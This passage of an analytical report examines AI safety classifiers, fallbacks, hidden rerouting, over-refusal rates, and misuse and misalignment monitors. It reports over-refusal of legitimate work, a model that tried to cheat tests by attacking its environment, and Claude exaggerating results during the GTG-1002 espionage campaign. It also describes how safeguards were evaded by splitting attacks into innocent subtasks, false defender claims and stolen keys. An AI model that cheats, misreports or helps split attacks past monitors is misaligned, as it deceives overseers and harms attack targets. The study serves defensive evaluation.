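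Opus 5's classifiers and the model itself sometimes produced very different results. In Anthropic's own test without classifiers, the model completed 99.82% of permitted requests. In this test, safety systems ended 39 of its 801 attempts, or 4.9%. The two tests used different tasks, but the contrast shows how much can go unmeasured when a test leaves out part of the product.

#### Fallbacks that look like success

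The 98 interruptions don't include fallbacks, in which Anthropic's system sends a flagged Fable 5 request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The agent gets a normal response and may finish the task, so a count of refusals would miss these fallbacks. Davidovich and colleagues recorded which model answered each request and found that Opus 4.8 answered at least one in 27.6% of the Fable 5 attempts, or about 221 of 801. Anthropic had reported 20.9% for the same benchmark.

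In 12.9% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 answered every request, so a programmer who chose Fable 5 would have received none of its work. Fable 5 refused in only seven of 801 attempts, one of the lowest refusal rates among the affected models. Counting every attempt with a fallback as a false positive would give a rate about 30 times the refusal rate.

The fallback can also fail. In a protein-design task, the system had already sent every request to Opus 4.8, which then refused the task too. Every Claude model in the study refused that task at least once, so switching between them wouldn't have reliably solved the problem.

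#### The 18 failures without restrictions

At the control level, safety systems flagged 28 attempts, and 18 of these ended in a failure that Davidovich and colleagues attribute to the intervention. Those failures made up 1.3% of the 1,335 attempts by the five affected combinations at that level. No combination had more than six such failures in its 267 attempts (2.2%).

The 1.3% figure excludes the seven combinations with no interruptions. Across all 12, the rate was 18 in 3,204, or about 0.6%, which describes this group of agents as a whole. The 1.3% figure is more relevant to people who use one of the affected products.

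All 98 interruptions, across the three levels, came from 16 of the 89 tasks, so neither average describes a typical task. The five affected combinations made 3,285 attempts at the other 73 tasks without interruption, apart from any fallbacks. On a task called "vulnerable-secret", the safety systems interrupted 18 of 45 attempts.

Some of the interruptions may have been intentional. One of the four most frequently flagged tasks involves breaking an old encryption method, and another is called "break-filter-js-from-html". Both are legitimate benchmark exercises, but they resemble dual-use work that companies may choose to block. Under the two-label approach, some of the 18 failures would count as errors from the user's point of view but not the company's.

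The safety systems were also inconsistent. OpenAI's stopped some attempts at the same task and let others continue, so a single run could easily have missed a problem. Three runs per task are better but still too few to estimate precisely how often any one task gets stopped.

In the study, flagged attempts did not rise steadily as restrictions tightened, although an agent that keeps running into restrictions and looking for ways around them might seem more suspicious to a classifier. There were 28 flagged attempts at the control level, 41 without administrator rights and 29 under the strictest restrictions. Opus 5 accounted for most of the increase without administrator rights.

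### The same models on attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counted refusals on two kinds of security work. The offensive tasks were 39 hacking-competition challenges from the Cybench benchmark, in which an agent breaks into a practice system or solves a similar puzzle. The defensive tasks were 31 questions about past attacks on a fictional company, which an agent answers by searching security logs. Each task ran three times.

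The table adds the interruptions from *Permission Denied* for the models that appear in both studies.

| Model | Offensive challenges refused | Defensive questions with a refusal | General command-line attempts interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 | 7 of 801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 43 of 801 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 801 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 801 |
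| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 | 2 of 801 |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of the offensive security challenges and none of the defensive questions. Both groups of tasks are legitimate, but companies have much more reason to restrict the offensive one. A security team that needs both kinds of help should therefore look at the two refusal rates separately.

Kassianik and colleagues set their agents to stop at the first detected refusal, whereas *Permission Denied* let Codex retry. They counted a refusal on an offensive task only if the attempt failed, but counted one on a defensive task even if the agent later answered correctly. They detected refusals from common refusal phrases in the agent's text and from the provider's content-filter signals.

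The success rates would be easy to misread without a separate count of refusals. Fable 5 solved none of the offensive challenges because it refused all of them before using any tools, so its score doesn't measure its hacking ability. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none and solved 86.4% with the larger of two budgets.

### From test results to everyday use

A false positive rate from a test can be hard to translate into how many false alarms a reviewer has to read or how many blocks a programmer encounters, because those numbers also depend on how much misuse there is and how many checks the system makes.

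#### When misuse is rare

When only one request in 1,000 is harmful, most flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's monitor. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would then have a precision of about 8%.

If half of the requests in a test were harmful, as in Anthropic's Claude Code test, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. Precision depends on the share of harmful requests, so precision measured on a balanced test is a very poor forecast for everyday traffic, though the false positive rate can carry over if the legitimate requests are similar.

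The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags in everyday traffic to be correct. A tester would need about 3,300 legitimate tasks with no false positives to establish with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. Most of the test sets in this section are much smaller.

#### When a test finds no refusals

Four of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested never refused any of the 731 repository tasks on safety grounds. To work out how high the true rate could still be, suppose each task has the same chance *f* of a wrongful refusal, independent of the others. The chance of seeing no refusals in 731 tasks is then (1 − *f*) raised to the power of 731. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the result:

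(1 − *f*)⁷³¹ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 0.4%

Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation. At a rate of 0.4%, a programmer who gave the agent 250 tasks a month would have about one wrongly refused. The true rate could be far lower, because the test can't distinguish 0.4% from zero.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the programmer's work. A sample with almost no security tasks would provide little information about security work, even if it were large.

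#### When one session has many checks

Auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate, which Anthropic measured in March 2026, applies to a single action. Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless actions in a session, the classifier checks all of them, and each check independently has a 0.4% chance of a wrongful block:

Chance of at least one block = 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The average would be 0.8 wrongful blocks per session. More than half of such sessions would therefore be interrupted at least once, even though the rate looks negligible for a single action.

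Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, as they did in *Permission Denied*. Suppose instead that all the errors occur in one-tenth of the sessions, where each check has a 4% chance of a wrongful block. The overall rate is still 0.4%, but only about 10% of sessions have any wrongful blocks, and those sessions average eight each.

This kind of clustering could explain why about 10% of one team's transcripts at Gusto included a denial, but so could independent errors in sessions with only about 26 checks. Readers could tell the two explanations apart only if a company published the number of checks and wrongful blocks in each session as well as the overall rate.

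## What happens to legitimate work that is flagged

A developer whose work is wrongly flagged can lose anything from a few seconds to a week of access. The loss depends on what the system does next and whether the developer finds out about it, but a false positive rate counts every wrongful flag equally.

### From a short delay to a lost account

The mildest outcome is a delay. When OpenAI runs an extra safety check, the response continues afterwards if the system can provide it safely. Otherwise, the product may withhold the response. OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower, defensive goal, but warns that rewording the request doesn't guarantee an answer.

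A program can easily miss a refusal that a person would notice in a chat window. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the company's servers report a refusal as a successful response, not an error. The content may be empty, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. Suppose the online shop runs a nightly script that asks a model to review the day's code changes. If the script checks only for errors, it could save an empty review, and the team might assume that the model found no problems.

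A block can also occur partway through an answer. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial output but still charges for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request blocked after 300,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $3.50, before any discount for cached text.

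With a fallback, the work continues on a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Claude's apps, including Claude Code, switch models automatically, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Flagged cybersecurity requests currently go from Fable to Opus 4.8. Companies that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

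The switch usually lasts longer than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the developer has turned on fallbacks, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The API also drops the reasoning that Fable 5.1 recorded earlier in the conversation, because the fallback model can't read it. One mistaken flag can affect an hour of work, which a count of flagged requests would not show.

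Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so work can be flagged even if the developer typed nothing suspicious. In the shop's repository, a test that imitates an attack could trigger the switch after the developer types "continue". If the developer returns to Fable, the same test may trigger it again. Anthropic advises editing the previous message, but this presumably won't help if the cause is a file the agent has already read.

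If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can then edit the message or send it to another model. Pausing suits users who need to know which model wrote each change, but not those who leave the agent running overnight.

Limits on an account also affect requests that nobody has flagged. OpenAI can temporarily cut off a customer's access to a model after enough suspicious API traffic. It mentions a 7-day period and directs customers who need access sooner to its support team. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags in Codex could cause OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a weaker model. Users can report a mistake, but OpenAI warns that this feedback "does not immediately remove account-level checks".

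Users whose work is flagged can find it hard to know what to do differently. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes a warning that didn't identify the prompt, the policy or what to avoid. The programmer worried about ordinary features such as logins, exports, backups and migrations. A precise explanation would help this person, but it would also help an attacker learn what they can do without being flagged.

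#### Who pays for a mistaken flag

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests refused before any output. By September, it was charging for those that concerned biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories where it measures few false positives.

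Cybersecurity refusals that come before any output are still free. This suggests that Anthropic considers false positives more common in cybersecurity, though it publishes no rates for the categories. A machine learning engineer may now have to pay for a wrongly refused request, while a programmer who is wrongly refused help with a login page does not.

### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 12 February 2026, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had become much slower during the afternoon and that its work felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post.

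OpenAI had designed its safeguards to send some flagged traffic to a less capable model, but the flagging seems to have been faulty. In another Hacker News discussion, started by usefulposter, a commenter described a bug that had wrongly flagged users, and believed OpenAI had fixed it. This evidence is second-hand, and the commenter did not say how many people the bug affected or how long it lasted. The original subscriber later reported that the rerouting had returned, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

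Users had little warning that their requests were being rerouted. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a statement, apparently from the company, that it planned to notify people in all Codex products when this happened, which suggests that some of the products did not yet have these notices.

#### Why an unannounced switch is hard to detect

Speed is a poor clue to which model produced a response, because heavy traffic or a difficult task could also slow it down. In the same forum thread, one user found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether the servers were overloaded.

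The quality of the work isn't much better as evidence. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex completes 80% of the shop's tasks and GPT-5.2 completes 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from successes and failures alone, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need this many tasks from each model:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

Few people run 290 comparable tasks on each model before forming an opinion. The subscriber on Hacker News was confident they could quickly notice the switch, and may have been right, but people who didn't notice had no reason to post.

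A hidden switch can also lead a developer to misdiagnose a problem. Suppose the shop's developer adds a paragraph to the project's AGENTS.md file at noon, and the system starts rerouting requests an hour later. The agent begins to break tests, so the developer blames the new paragraph and deletes it. If the rerouting ends that evening, the agent improves, and deleting the paragraph appears to have fixed the problem.

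The same problem affects audits. A company may have approved one model to work on its payment code, and its configuration file will still name that model after a switch. If reviewers later investigate a security hole, they might blame the approved model for code that another model wrote. As Vaughan points out, Codex's session files record the change of model, so an audit needs to check those files as well as the configuration.

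By April, Vaughan was describing an in-product notice for rerouted requests, but ordinary work was still being flagged. One user had been flagged while reorganising the interface of their own program. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), an August post, gives examples that include writing a test harness that feeds a program random input and reviewing how a project stores its passwords.

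OpenAI had warned in February that developers might be affected while it calibrated its classifiers. The need to calibrate is a reasonable argument for accepting some mistakes with a new and potentially dangerous model, but it doesn't explain why users had to find out from a log. One commenter in the discussion started by usefulposter objected to paying for a weaker model without having agreed to it, an objection that would apply even if every flag were correct.

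### Visible and hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

From the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic reported that, in early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback. It had accepted extra false positives so that it could make the model generally available.

#### What the 5% figure means

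The remaining share, less than 5%, includes sessions in which someone was attempting misuse as well as legitimate work that Anthropic deliberately blocked as a safety margin, so it is not a false positive rate.

Nearly all sessions were probably legitimate. If so, the classifiers interrupted at most roughly 5% of legitimate sessions. The rate could be higher for particular groups, such as programmers who work on password checks every day.

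The figure also covers all kinds of sessions, including short chats. A coding agent sends many requests to finish one task, which may partly explain why Davidovich and colleagues found a fallback in 27.6% of Fable 5's attempts at command-line tasks.

#### The limit that users couldn't see

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports another restriction described in the model's system card. When a request appeared to concern frontier model development, such as building infrastructure for training large AI models, the system would make Fable 5's answer less effective without telling the user.

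This was harder to detect than the rerouting in Codex. The subscriber in February could find GPT-5.2's name in a log, but Fable 5 presumably still wrote the weakened answers, so a log would have shown the expected model. A programmer who received poor advice about training software could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or its answer had been weakened.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure includes the requests Anthropic meant to limit, so it isn't a false positive rate. The affected requests would have been concentrated among people who build AI systems, so some of those people could have encountered the limit repeatedly.

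Researchers and developers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the limit strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for research it was making harder for others.

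Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports why the company had hidden it. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic expected to release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

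But each false positive does more harm when the limit is hidden, which weakens this argument. Suppose a hidden limit wrongly affects 10 programmers, and each loses two eight-hour days looking for a bug that came from the weakened advice. Together they lose 160 hours. If a visible limit wrongly affects 100 programmers and each loses five minutes, the total is about eight hours. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a safeguard with fewer false positives can still do more harm to legitimate users.

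The reversal settled only the complaint about secrecy. Flagged requests now fall back visibly to another model, and the API returns a reason. Anthropic still restricts work such as distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design, and it acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the classifier. A company spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the category.

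### Benchmark scores that combine two models

Even a visible fallback can distort a benchmark, because an automated test may never display the notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how testers struggled with Fable 5. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to see which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. In the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had set up a fallback.

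A refusal can also look like an ordinary failure. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model attempted and got wrong. Testers can make the software raise an error instead, and it records any fallback.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published Fable 5's scores both ways.

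| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers to refused questions | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The science score fell by almost 38 percentage points, so the safeguards must have refused at least that share of the questions. The overall score barely changed. A programmer could reasonably rely on the overall score for general work, but it could badly mislead them about a subject the classifiers cover.

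Neither column measures Fable 5 alone, because the first includes answers from Opus 4.8 and the second counts questions Fable 5 never attempted as ones it couldn't answer. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average.

In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, safeguards diverted some tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the change of model, because the diverted tasks were mainly in science. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The testers put the refusal rate at about 35%, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, if all three pass rates cover the same set.

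The score with fallbacks is probably the most useful for someone choosing a coding tool, because it resembles what a customer receives. But Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, so the score may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

### Fable 5's July classifier

Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 three weeks after the model's launch. On 12 June, the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time. It restored access on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases.

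The technique had led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had enabled only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

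By that account, blocking the technique did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, while the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If the shop's developer asked Fable 5 to trace the lockout bug, the request was now more likely to go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but didn't publish its size, so the June figure of under 5% may not apply to July.

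The alternative, a suspended Fable 5, may have been worse for most customers, because a programmer who occasionally falls back to Opus 4.8 is better off than one who can't use Fable 5 at all. That argument depends on whether the government would have accepted a narrower fix, which outsiders can't easily judge. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and promised to refine the classifier.

### Interruptions in GPT-6 Astra

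Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned on 1 September 2026 that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. The warning covered tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity and tasks where an agent runs for a long time.

Two systems can cause these interruptions. One looks for misuse by the customer. The other, a misalignment monitor, checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is doing something unauthorised. A developer with a harmless request can therefore be interrupted because of how the agent carries it out.

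How much a flag disrupts legitimate work depends on where the agent is running. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API, the task stops. Suppose the shop uses the API to move its customer records to a new database, and the monitor stops the agent after it has copied half of them. Someone then has to find out which records the agent copied before restarting the job.

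OpenAI tested whether Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, would cheat on very difficult security tasks by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If Astra is as restrained in everyday use, most of the monitor's interruptions will be mistakes, just as most misuse flags are false alarms when misuse is rare. OpenAI keeps the monitor as a second layer of defence because even one unauthorised action by such a capable model could do serious harm.

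OpenAI also expected the protections against misuse to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI argued that releasing the same abilities without safeguards would make attackers more effective. It gave no expected rate of mistaken interruptions, and its warning predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so the warning can't be used to estimate how often either version stops legitimate work.

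Proving a legitimate purpose doesn't remove all of these problems. OpenAI's trusted access programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier and a more restricted Red tier. According to OpenAI, approved users may still have requests blocked, slowed or rerouted, and Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. Blue users can get fewer refusals by using GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead. Some people also lost their Blue access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. The company apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that it would restore their access.

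## Harmful work accepted as ordinary engineering

A safeguard can also fail to stop someone who means harm. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, missed more than a fifth of the difficult prompts it should have flagged. Such misses are hard to avoid because harmful software projects consist mostly of steps that honest programmers take every day.

A programmer moving an online shop's customer records to a new provider connects to the database, exports the customer table, compresses the file and uploads it to an outside server. A thief would take the same steps, and the difference is who owns the database and the server, which programmers rarely think to mention. An agent that receives these steps one at a time, perhaps in separate sessions, has even less information to judge by. When the user is a thief, the agent may do exactly what the user authorised, but the user had no right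 to authorise it. This differs from the overeager actions that auto mode misses, in which the agent exceeds an honest request.

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, a post by the security company Irregular, warns that refusal rules based on the topic or the user's stated purpose can restrict defenders too much and still fail when someone splits a harmful workflow across several harmless-looking prompts.

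### Requests that leave out the purpose

In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (2026), Xu, Feng and colleagues at Purdue University tested coding agents on requests that describe a series of technical operations without revealing their harmful purpose. The researchers divided cybersecurity into fields and subfields, generated requests for each, and used a panel of language models to check that the result would still be harmful. They then gave the final set of about 2,200 requests to nine agents in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

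Removing the stated purpose from a harmful request tests whether an agent can work out what the requested operations would do. Other tests may not distinguish this ability from recognising harmful words. For example, an agent may refuse a request to steal passwords because it recognises the word "steal", then carry out the same operations when the user describes them neutrally.

Safety varied widely between fields, so a narrow test could miss that an agent reliable in one field is unsafe in another. Checking each step as the agent worked caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the original prompt, though some still got through. This makes sense because evidence of harm often appears late in the task. In the shop example, the upload's destination may not appear until the last command, after the agent has already exported the customer table.

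Xu and colleagues also tried a dry run, in which the model works through its planned actions and their plausible consequences before running anything. This produced a meaningful part of the improvement seen with step-by-step checks. They conclude that safe behaviour depends on working out a prompt's consequences from partial information. The dry-run result suggests that models can sometimes foresee harm they overlook when they respond directly.

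However, a dry run can't supply missing facts. In the customer records example, it would show personal data reaching an outside server whether the user was a thief or an employee. The test's labels are uncertain for the same reason, since a security tester with permission might send some of these requests. Results on harmful requests also need to be read alongside results on similar legitimate work, as with OpenAI's malware tests.

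### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

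The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and assigned these to separate Claude subagents. The software tracked the overall attack and combined the results, so a subagent could complete its task without seeing the rest of the attack.

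Claude therefore misjudged both the users' authority and the purpose of the tasks. Both mistakes were understandable given what a single conversation contained. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools for penetration testing, so its commands would have looked much like a real tester's. Disbelieving every user who claims to be doing authorised security work would not be a good solution. In the student defence competition described earlier, older models refused legitimate requests more often when users said they were defenders.

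Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and preparing an attack, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. It also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

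Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person could have done by hand. No individual request would have revealed this pattern. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running, but detection came too late to prevent some break-ins.

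#### What has changed since

After the attack, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models had real-time safeguards that blocked requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. The company was also routing higher-risk dual-use work through a verification programme. On models with these controls, claiming to be a tester in the conversation should no longer be enough to get help with such work.

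Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The methods it had documented in the espionage case had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone political activist. Free software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

In one group, a lead agent divided the work among many subagents and saved records so that later sessions could continue the campaign. Two of the operators were undergraduates. These cases show that splitting up an attack no longer takes a government's resources. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are.

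### Monitoring a session or an account

A simple calculation shows why it helps to consider several requests together. Suppose one project in 1,000 is harmful, and each of its steps is twice as likely to appear in a harmful project as in a legitimate one. If the steps are independent, the odds of harm after *n* steps are:

Odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 2ⁿ

After one step, the chance of harm is only 0.2%, so blocking the request would almost certainly be a mistake. The chance rises to about 11% after seven steps and about 51% after ten, but a check that examines each request separately never produces an estimate above 0.2%.

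Each step in a session adds less evidence than it would if the steps were independent. Someone who exports a customer table for an honest migration is also likely to compress and upload it. An authorised penetration test may look like an attack from beginning to end, so examining more of the session could make a monitor more confident in the wrong answer.

#### Finding the point where harm begins

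*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Part of the benchmark uses 582 harmful tasks, each of which earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. Some transcripts mix unrelated harmless requests in with the harmful ones.

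Monitors that judged the agent's actions would give a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. But under this measure, a warning counts just as much if it comes after the damage is done.

Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured whether a monitor's first warning came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would not be based on anything the agent had done, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft. When the harmful task was split up, all the monitors did poorly on this measure, and the median window in which a warning counted was only ten messages.

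The transcripts are partly artificial, since a language model wrote the agent's responses and simulated the tools. The benchmark also allows a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. That rate would be far too high in everyday use, where misuse is so rare that nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

#### Innocent signals add up too

Monitoring an account over weeks can connect steps that an attacker has spread across sessions. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5.3-Codex because it found that the most serious cyber risks are best assessed as whole campaigns rather than separate actions. Automated systems examine flagged sessions more deeply, and people review some high-risk cases. If an account shows signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, OpenAI may act against dual-use work that it would otherwise allow.

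Mistaken flags also accumulate over that time. A programmer who sends 5,000 harmless requests a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistaken flag, would average five flags a month. A rule that acted on the first flag would catch more than 99% of such users, while waiting for 15 flags would catch fewer than one in 4,000. But a programmer who repairs login systems, and whose requests each have a 1% chance of a flag, would average 50 and exceed the 15-flag limit every month. An attacker who needed only ten suspicious requests would stay below it.

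OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "relatively coarse-grained" and expected its monitor to flag valuable legitimate work, which is one reason it created its trusted access programme.

Counting suspicious requests is a poor way to find the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 recognised attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002 stood out because it chained techniques together with little human help. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and attackers who escaped notice may look different.

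How the score combines evidence also affects innocent users. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Anthropic's score instead adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so a person with no apparent bad intent can still get a high score. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who accidentally creates attack code that could spread by itself. They want to detect such cases, and adding the components also helps when an attacker hides their intent, but it can draw attention to someone who has done nothing wrong.

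Attackers can also hide behind other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, the lone activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The owners' ordinary work may make the account look less suspicious. If the monitor detects the attack, the company may suspend the customer whose key was stolen.

### When a weaker model could do the same work

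A missed case matters less if the attacker could easily have got the same help elsewhere. This was Anthropic's argument in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and several less capable models turned out to find the same flaws. The extra harm from a missed case can be written as:

Extra harm = *H* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *H* is the harm a successful attack would do, *p*₁ is its chance of success with the model's help, and *p*₀ is its chance of success with whatever else the attacker could use. A miss adds little expected harm if it raises the chance from 40% to 42%, but a great deal if it raises the chance from 5% to 42%. When people disagree about how serious a miss is, it is often because they disagree about *p*₀.

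Anthropic applies this reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale covers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that adds no capability beyond existing tools is rated informational without further scoring, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

The choice of models for the comparison is debatable. Of those that Anthropic tested, Kimi K2.7 is probably the most persuasive example. It comes from a Chinese series whose weights anyone can download, so no company can withdraw it. Opus 4.8 is less persuasive because Anthropic controls access to it and could restrict it too. If every company cites its rivals' models, they can all justify leaving the same gap open.

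The value of *p*₀ also depends on the attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that unskilled attackers used to need malicious code from better programmers to exploit even known flaws, but Claude Code can now write and run that code on demand. Che, Poveda and colleagues focus on the same group in *Script Kiddie Uplift* because they expect low-skilled attackers to gain the most from AI coding help. Anthropic's draft scale gives its highest capability ratings to jailbreaks that help experts, so one that helped only novices would score lower, even though novices presumably far outnumber experts.

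Anthropic's own cases show that attackers can do serious damage with less capable models. In the cyber operations described in its September report, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. At one airline, criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards greatly reduced the model's usefulness for such attacks, but Fable was also available for only the last part of the period. The cases support the claim that attackers have alternatives to Fable 5, but they also make it hard to argue that a task is harmless because Opus can do it.

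Testing models one at a time may also underestimate the risk. RAND observed one model build on the progress a different model had made against a target, which saved time and money. An attacker could use a weaker model for the easy steps and a stronger one only where the weaker one failed, and neither model's developer would have a record of the whole attack.

The US government responded to the Fable 5 bypass with export controls, so it evidently didn't consider the bypass minor. But according to Anthropic, government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the July classifier and agreed that both were extremely strong.

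The comparison with weaker models is most convincing for a single result, such as a flaw that many models can find. It is less convincing for a long campaign like GTG-1002's, where the attackers gained mainly from having a model do thousands of steps that would otherwise have required skilled people. A weaker model might manage any one of those steps and still fail to complete the campaign.

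## Ways to reduce false positives

A company can reduce false positives just by blocking less. Switching its classifier off would eliminate them, but would also stop it from catching attacks. To tell whether a fall in blocks is an improvement, the company also needs to check how much more harmful work gets through.

Some remedies can reduce both false positives and false negatives because they give the system clearer rules or missing facts. Others correct mistakes afterwards. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second stage allows most of the harmless actions that the first stage flags.

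### Rewriting the rules for biology

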